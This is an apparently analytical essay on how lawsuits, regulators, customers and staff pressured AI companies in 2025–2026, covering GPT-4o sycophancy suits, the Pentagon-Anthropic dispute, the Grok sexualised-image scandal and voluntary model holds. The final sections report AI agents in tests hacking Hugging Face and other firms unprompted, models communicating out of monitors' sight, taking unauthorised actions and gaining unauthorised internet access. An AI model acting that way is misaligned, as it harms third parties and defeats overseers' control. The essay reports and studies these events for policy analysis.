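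OpenAI has a broader defence that could defeat much of this litigation. In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a court accepted this, plaintiffs could not claim strict products liability. They could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

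State governments are using a different kind of law. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, Bernard and Hendrix report. They also allege that sycophancy was a way to build dependency and keep people talking. This legal theory fills a gap in market discipline. Customers have to rely on what a company tells them about its testing, and these suits would make it costly to mislead them.

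Lawsuits can also reveal information that customers would not otherwise see. In the litigation over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI asked a federal court to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. On 3 December the judge ordered most of them made public by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had closed the shooter's first account in June 2025 without telling the police, because it judged that the conversations didn't show an imminent and credible risk.

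The victims in that case were bystanders rather than customers. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their allegation that officials responsible for public relations overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI calls this false. If the plaintiffs prove it, the case will show how a company's concern for its image can work against safety.

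### What followed publicity, lawsuits and statute

The dates of OpenAI's changes give some idea of which kind of pressure mattered, though they can't prove what caused each one.

| Change | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the sycophantic update | 28 April 2025 | Public complaints |
| Behaviour problems become grounds to block a launch | 2 May 2025 | Public complaints |
| Reminders to take a break in long conversations | 4 August 2025 | Press reports about delusional users |
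| Return of GPT-4o for paying users | August 2025 | Customer protest |
| Parental controls | 29 September 2025 | The Raine suit |
| Legal duties on suicide prevention and minors | 1 January 2026 | California's SB 243 |

The parental controls have the clearest link to a lawsuit. OpenAI promised the controls in a post about helping users in crisis, published on the day the Raines sued. They let parents link their account to a teenager's, restrict the teenager's account and receive an alert if OpenAI sees signs of serious distress. But the suit also brought a lot of publicity. Before the controls appeared, the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots and Adam's father had testified to the Senate. OpenAI was responding to possible damages, bad press and possible new legislation at once.

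SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, regulates "companion chatbots". Its definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, which probably includes ChatGPT. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

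OpenAI had already introduced several of these measures, so the statute probably changed its product less than the publicity and the lawsuits did. But SB 243 prevents the company from quietly dropping them when customers find them annoying, which is a realistic concern. The day after Newsom signed the bill, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions on conversations about mental health in most cases. He said that the company now had better safety tools, and that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He may well have been right about those people, who greatly outnumber the users in danger, but a company that follows the preferences of its average customer can still leave that smaller group exposed.

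The law also has gaps, such as not requiring an operator to tell parents that a child is suicidal. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his parents allege that ChatGPT alerted nobody in the 23 days after he asked it about ending his life. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until someone independent has verified that it is safe. A court that granted this would impose something close to prior approval for use by children, in a case that began as a claim for damages.

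### The Pentagon penalises a refusal

The GPT-4o cases mostly involve millions of small customers, but in early 2026 Anthropic faced pressure from a single very large one, the Pentagon, which wanted its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic had signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, and the military was using its model Claude on classified networks.

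Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models are too unreliable for such weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law doesn't yet account for this.

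Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, and that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. This is a serious argument, because Anthropic's managers don't answer to voters as a government does, and a commander can't easily plan around a contractor's veto. But it depends on existing law being adequate, which was the point in dispute.

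When the Pentagon's deadline passed on 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon formally confirmed this in early March. The designation exists mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary could use for sabotage. Hegseth went further and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The company replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in defence contracts.

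Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was worried about relying on Claude, it could simply have stopped using it. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it reviewed the case. Other agencies could therefore go back to using Claude, but the Pentagon's ban stayed in place. Neither preliminary ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

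Judge Lin distinguished the Pentagon's ending a contract because it disliked the terms from its trying to stop other companies from dealing with the supplier. Ending a contract is ordinary market discipline, even if the buyer wants fewer safeguards, but the Pentagon's attempt to restrict other companies used state power that no private customer has.

### Consumers take sides

On the evening Hegseth announced the penalty, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Some consumers reacted at once. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. New downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% that day, while Claude's rose 51%, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

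These figures are easy to overread. Sensor Tower's percentages show changes over a day or two but not the daily numbers they started from, and someone who deletes an app may keep the subscription or come back. Claude was also growing before the dispute, after advertising during the Super Bowl. The QuitGPT boycott had also started earlier, partly over a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting Trump. Some people left ChatGPT because they objected to the company's politics, and there is no good way to separate them from people who cared about surveillance or weapons.

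The reaction suggests that customers will sometimes punish a company over harm to other people, since few of those who deleted ChatGPT probably expected to face an autonomous weapon themselves. But switching apps was easy, because both companies offer a free version and the products do much the same things. The dispute was also unusually easy to follow, because both sides argued in public and one company refused terms just before its rival signed a deal. Customers rarely get such a clear comparison when developers differ in their safety testing.

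Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording that prohibits intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Criticism from its own staff probably also contributed. The wording is public, but customers can't see what happens on a classified network, so they can't check whether the military keeps to it.

A developer might still side with the large buyer because of the sums involved. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion run rate the company reported that February. About 417,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would replace the agreement's revenue. The designation threatened far more because it could frighten away other businesses. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company multiple billions of dollars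 in revenue in 2026. Replacing $2 billion would take more than eight million new subscribers paying the same price for a full year. Anthropic kept its two restrictions anyway, but a developer with less money, or with more of its business in defence, might not have been able to afford to.

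## The Grok image scandal

Most of the people who complained about GPT-4o had used it, whereas Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, mainly harmed people who had not asked it for anything.

Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. A user could reply to someone's photograph, mention the account and ask for a change, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. xAI had also offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website since August 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports that users got a button for editing any image on X just before Christmas. Requests to undress people grew through December, then multiplied after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I.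 Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date.

Users didn't need tricks to get past the safeguards. Typically, a woman posted a photograph of herself and a stranger replied with an instruction to Grok to put her in a bikini. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. In 97.5% of the replies, the person who called on Grok had not written the original post, though this figure includes people who only wanted a question answered. Many victims had accounts on X, but closing an account wouldn't remove pictures that strangers had already made. The harm was therefore close to third-party harm, which reputational pressure does little to limit.

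### How many images

Three groups made the most careful counts, and all of them used AI models to sort the pictures.

| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in total |
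| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% showed sexualised women, or 1.8 million in total |

The counts differ mainly because the analysts looked for different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, included men, women and children, and counted sexual poses as well as underwear and swimwear. The Times counted only women and chose a cautious figure. Bouchaud looked only at clothing, and most of the period he studied came before the surge. Early estimates varied much more. The detection company Copyleaks reported about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. The researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%, according to TechSpot (2026).

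A model can detect a bikini in an image but can't determine whether the person shown agreed to the picture, so each total probably includes some images that their subjects wanted, as Musk wanted the one of himself. Although it isn't a count of victims, the Times's 1.8 million is the safest figure for the scale of the problem.

The number of images of children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in classification. Bouchaud manually reviewed the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services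 Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is the middle of an estimate, not a minimum. The Center's classification also did not determine which images were illegal.

### Users and investors stayed

Grok's images were public by default and newspapers around the world reported on them, whereas outsiders usually learn little about a safety failure. The chance that outsiders would learn of the harm and blame the company, which is d in the release inequality, was close to 1, but the company still lost little measurable business.

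Grok's monthly users rose from about 47 million in December to 60 million in January, and its downloads from about 11 million to 16 million, according to Similarweb figures reported by Aigazine (2026). Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) estimates that Grok also entered the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's App Store for the first time, at number nine. Fortune (2026) reported another firm's data showing that Grok's share of the chatbot app market reached 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that engagement on X had just reached a record high. He didn't mention the images, and other news may have contributed to the engagement.

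These figures don't show that the scandal attracted users, since January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row. The app might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but new users more than replaced anyone who left in protest. Apple had a much stronger sanction than any individual customer, since removing the app would have stopped new iPhone downloads at once. Grok's place in the January ranking means Apple was still distributing it during the month.

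Investors didn't visibly punish the company either. On 6 January xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority. This is weak evidence of what they thought about the images, because the deal had been in progress for months, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). Most of the commitments may well have come before the surge.

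The round valued xAI at $230 billion. On 2 February SpaceX bought the company at a valuation of $250 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. That price is weak evidence about market discipline, since Musk ran both companies and SpaceX paid in its own shares. French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites. If they are right, the company expected to profit from the attention.

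### What led to the January restriction

Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). X replied by the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on the next working day.

| Date in 2026 | Company and market | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | | France opens an investigation |
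| 5–6 January | xAI announces its funding; X reports record engagement | Ofcom contacts X |
| 8–9 January | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok; Ofcom's deadline passes |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14–15 January | X announces a restriction on images of real people | California opens an inquiry; Malaysia and Indonesia have already blocked Grok |
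| 26 January | | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 2 February | SpaceX buys xAI | |

The OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also records an investigation in Brazil.

The company first blamed its users, with Musk saying on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before this change and virtually all of them afterwards. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called the change "monetizing abuse".

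By 15 January X had announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction covered paying users too, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Hodge (2026), in *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. (Conger and colleagues describe the restriction without this condition, so it may have been wider in practice.)

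X restricted the images only in countries where they are illegal, which suggests that it was responding mainly to the law. A company that feared losing customers would have had little reason to limit the restriction this way, because people can find the images just as repellent where they are legal. The timing also supports this interpretation, as X announced the restriction ten days after Ofcom first contacted it. On 14 January, Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Parliament he had heard that X was acting to comply fully with British law.

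Still, no British or European regulator had ordered the change, and the threat of enforcement coincided with enormous publicity. The publicity had helped bring the regulators in, so nobody can fully separate their effects. X also seems to have started making the change before announcing it. Around half of the images in AI Forensics' December sample showed people in minimal attire, but by 13–14 January the share was below 10%.

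At least on paper, the law was a bigger threat to X than its users were. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Sacra estimates that xAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was roughly $500 million, excluding X's advertising. Ten per cent of that would be $50 million, or a quarter of 1% of the money xAI had just raised. X's advertising revenue would add to the fine, but the bigger threat was probably a court order, which could cause the loss of business that the market hadn't. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site in the UK, or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from it.

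### What Grok could still do

The restriction applied only to Grok's account on X. On 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that Grok could produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. It had earlier seen far more explicit material from the website than from X.

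The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* tested the website after X put the tool behind a paywall. Its researchers could make nudified images, including of minors, without logging in or proving their age. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes a Reuters test in which Grok produced sexualised images even when the user said that the person shown had not consented.

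Some pictures that Grok had already posted also remained available. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

Public pressure was strongest where the images were public. Closing the most visible route reduced the company's embarrassment, but people could still make images where researchers and reporters had trouble counting them. The law had a similar gap, since the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, applied to Grok inside X but not to Grok's website and apps, according to AI Forensics. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also limited outside scrutiny of its own network by blocking research into sexualised images there by his organisation,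 AlgorithmWatch.

### Investigations without a decision

Kendall said in January that Ofcom's investigation "must not take months and months". The case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began. Ofcom hadn't even issued a provisional notice, which it must do before it can find that X broke the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives no date for a decision, and Ofcom said only that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

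The October update did report that X had fixed one problem after Ofcom found and raised it, which was that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. The investigation therefore changed X's conduct without a final decision, although this problem wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. After the fix, Ofcom set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

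Some of the delay comes from fair procedure, which requires Ofcom to gather evidence and let X respond to provisional findings. Gaps in the law probably made the case harder too. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, warned in January that the Online Safety Act doesn't clearly cover generative AI. The Act deals with images that people share, but a user of Grok's app can make one without sharing it. In 2025 Parliament had passed a law making it an offence to create or request such images, but the government hadn't brought the offence fully into force when the scandal began. The government then promised to do so quickly, and to ban nudification tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked.

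The European Commission faced fewer legal gaps. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X did this properly for Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission could have used these rules before the scandal, to ask about Grok when X first put the chatbot on its network. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which lists such images among the risks to identify.

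The Commission can impose interim measures while it investigates, The Paypers notes. Its Grok case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. Vergnolle says the US administration is pressing European regulators to relax their enforcement of the Act. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and interface design. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for correcting violations of the Act, MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports, but that approval didn't decide the Grok case.

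Private plaintiffs have also sued. Vergnolle cites a complaint alleging that xAI failed to install "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle also cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. As with the testing of GPT-4o, customers couldn't have known this beforehand.

### The EU bans nudification tools

European legislators responded by adding a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill already under discussion. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May and that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The ban did not apply until 2 December, eleven months after the surge. Eleven months is quick for EU legislation but very slow compared with the nine days in which the tool produced millions of images.

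The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual and intimate images of people who haven't consented. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the May agreement covered tools built to generate such material and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. The second category matters most for frontier developers, because a general chatbot such as Grok has many legitimate uses. The ban is a direct legal limit on release, though it doesn't require prior approval. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court.

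Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The other, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. Together the leading sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October.

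The authorities weren't fully ready when the ban started, though they had known the date since July. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. On the first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. Much of the enforcement will fall to Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, and the Irish AI Office was only five months old. Still, one day is too short to test any law, and obscure websites may be harder to reach than a company like xAI.

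## Models held back without a legal order in 2026

xAI restricted Grok only after millions of pictures had spread and regulators had started asking questions. Anthropic and OpenAI held back several models in 2026 although no regulator or court had ordered it. These holds are the strongest evidence that frontier developers can restrain themselves. They differ a good deal in what they stopped, because a company that delays a release may go on training the model and using it internally.

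### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from February to June, according to an October post by Amodei quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Chosen partners could use the model from April, but ordinary customers could not. The concern was its ability to find software vulnerabilities. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the risks the model revealed could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security.

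Anthropic held Mythos back even though market pressure to do so should have been weak. Most of the people at risk had no dealings with the company, and few victims of an attack would have traced it to the model. Customers also had little reason to demand caution, because Anthropic hadn't announced Mythos when the hold began.

Amodei estimated that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Outsiders can't check this, since nobody knows how much customers would have paid for the model in those months. Anthropic also kept part of the benefit by using the model internally, since Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

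### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out a task by operating other programs. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage.

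OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* supply most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| About 14 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
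| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack about six days before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face had the skills to notice, but a hospital might have taken much longer or never learned where the attack came from. OpenAI's monitoring had also missed other warning signs. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what was in effect a message board, and that the company discovered this only after the attack.

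Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three unnamed organisations. Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test. One company's bad publicity may have prompted the others to check their records or report incidents sooner.

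Google was slower, taking about four months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, also during a test. It disclosed this on 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Until then, customers who might have objected did not know about the hacks.

Investigators sometimes can't tell whose AI agents were responsible for an incident. On 28 September the research group Transluce reported that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce found that the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

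Most official inquiries have followed the companies' own. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI already had some legal exposure when it decided what to do next.

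### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks. It covered only the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) that prepares models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI still began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the commercial cost of the pause was probably modest.

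Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took the pause as a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that the right delay has no fixed length and should give a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard. Her argument leaves open who decides what is reasonable, a decision OpenAI made for itself in August.

Anthropic then revealed its own pause. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September that the company had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The public learned about the pause only after it had begun.

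OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, an internal model had gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the affected training run, then suspended all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with outside tools. The pause didn't cover its less capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and promised to resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

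### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company described the problem as balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. KTVU gives no new release date.

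OpenAI had stronger commercial reasons to hold this model back than Anthropic had with Mythos. A business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts is harmed directly if the agent exceeds its instructions, and it knows which company supplied the agent. Large customers might have abandoned the product after a few such failures. OpenAI lost a launch, but a bad one could have done its business more harm, and it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

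People who weren't OpenAI's customers were also at risk, as Hugging Face had found. They and the customers wanted the same thing, so the case can't show how much OpenAI would give up for non-customers.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In a statement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the delay was meant to improve the protection of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*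 (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay in January if progress is too slow.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both measures but says the release pause lasts six weeks. The release pause has no stated length, and the six weeks apply to pretraining, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

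The exceptions are fairly wide. Small-scale research continues during the pretraining delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable, but safety and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the release pause either started later or didn't cover them.

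Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is almost half its lead. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that build its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The transfers may be the larger sacrifice, since Nolan's Fortune report describes the first group's as indefinite.

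It is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

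The best outside evidence of a delay comes from a securities filing. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement but accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus. Securities law therefore made the delay more believable, although no law had required Anthropic to delay.

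Embedded evaluators could provide another check. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access to its models. As originally proposed, such evaluators may publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). This freedom to publish would make it hard for Anthropic to break its 14-day rule quietly, if the evaluators examine how its researchers use each new model.

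### Rivals that carried on

Google at first gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, Business Today reported. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's September call to slow down, but Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his company's own delay of a Muse model. On this view, each company can decide when to wait, which is reasonable if the company can recognise the danger and would bear most of the harm from a wrong decision.

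Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If he is right, voluntary restraint will widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those outsiders can examine, and customers will know even less about the riskiest models.

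### Why the companies waited

The timing rules out some explanations for some of the holds.

| Hold | What had already happened | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from February | Little public pressure over the model | The publicised break-ins, the staff letter, the midterm elections |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | The Hugging Face break-in, the staff letter, departures of safety staff | The Senate inquiry, the midterm elections |
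| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | More incidents, researchers' objections | The midterm elections |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, decided by 26 October | Anthropic's own incidents, a public resignation | The midterm elections, the stock-market listing |

Concern for reputation best explains OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped some training after the break-in was widely reported, when it had an obvious need to show that it was in control. But it would also have needed time to repair its systems, so the timing is consistent with a purely technical decision too. Reputation explains Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos less well. Anthropic could foresee terrible headlines about criminals using the model, but those would have appeared only if criminals did use it and someone found out.

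Employees of frontier developers had more information than the public, and more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. It was circulating by 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. Reece (2026) quotes its central claim, that society "may need the option to buy time". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. They did not ask their own companies to stop at once, so the August pauses were not simply a concession to the letter.

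Resignations put more direct pressure on a company. Axios reported that by 19 August OpenAI had lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; and two other senior people with safety experience. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Amodei's first essay appeared shortly afterwards and, according to Infobae, repeated much of Coxon's diagnosis without naming him. The clearest case of staff pressure is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after researchers objected to its release.

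Even so, staff seem to get less than they ask for. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, reports that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks.

New legislation was a weak threat for most of the year. In July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already asking for some form of oversight, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They may still have feared a new law, since a company may ask for one in order to shape it. But in September Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic had also decided on its pretraining delay before the Democrats won Congress on 3 November,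 though the result may have affected how prominently it announced the delay.

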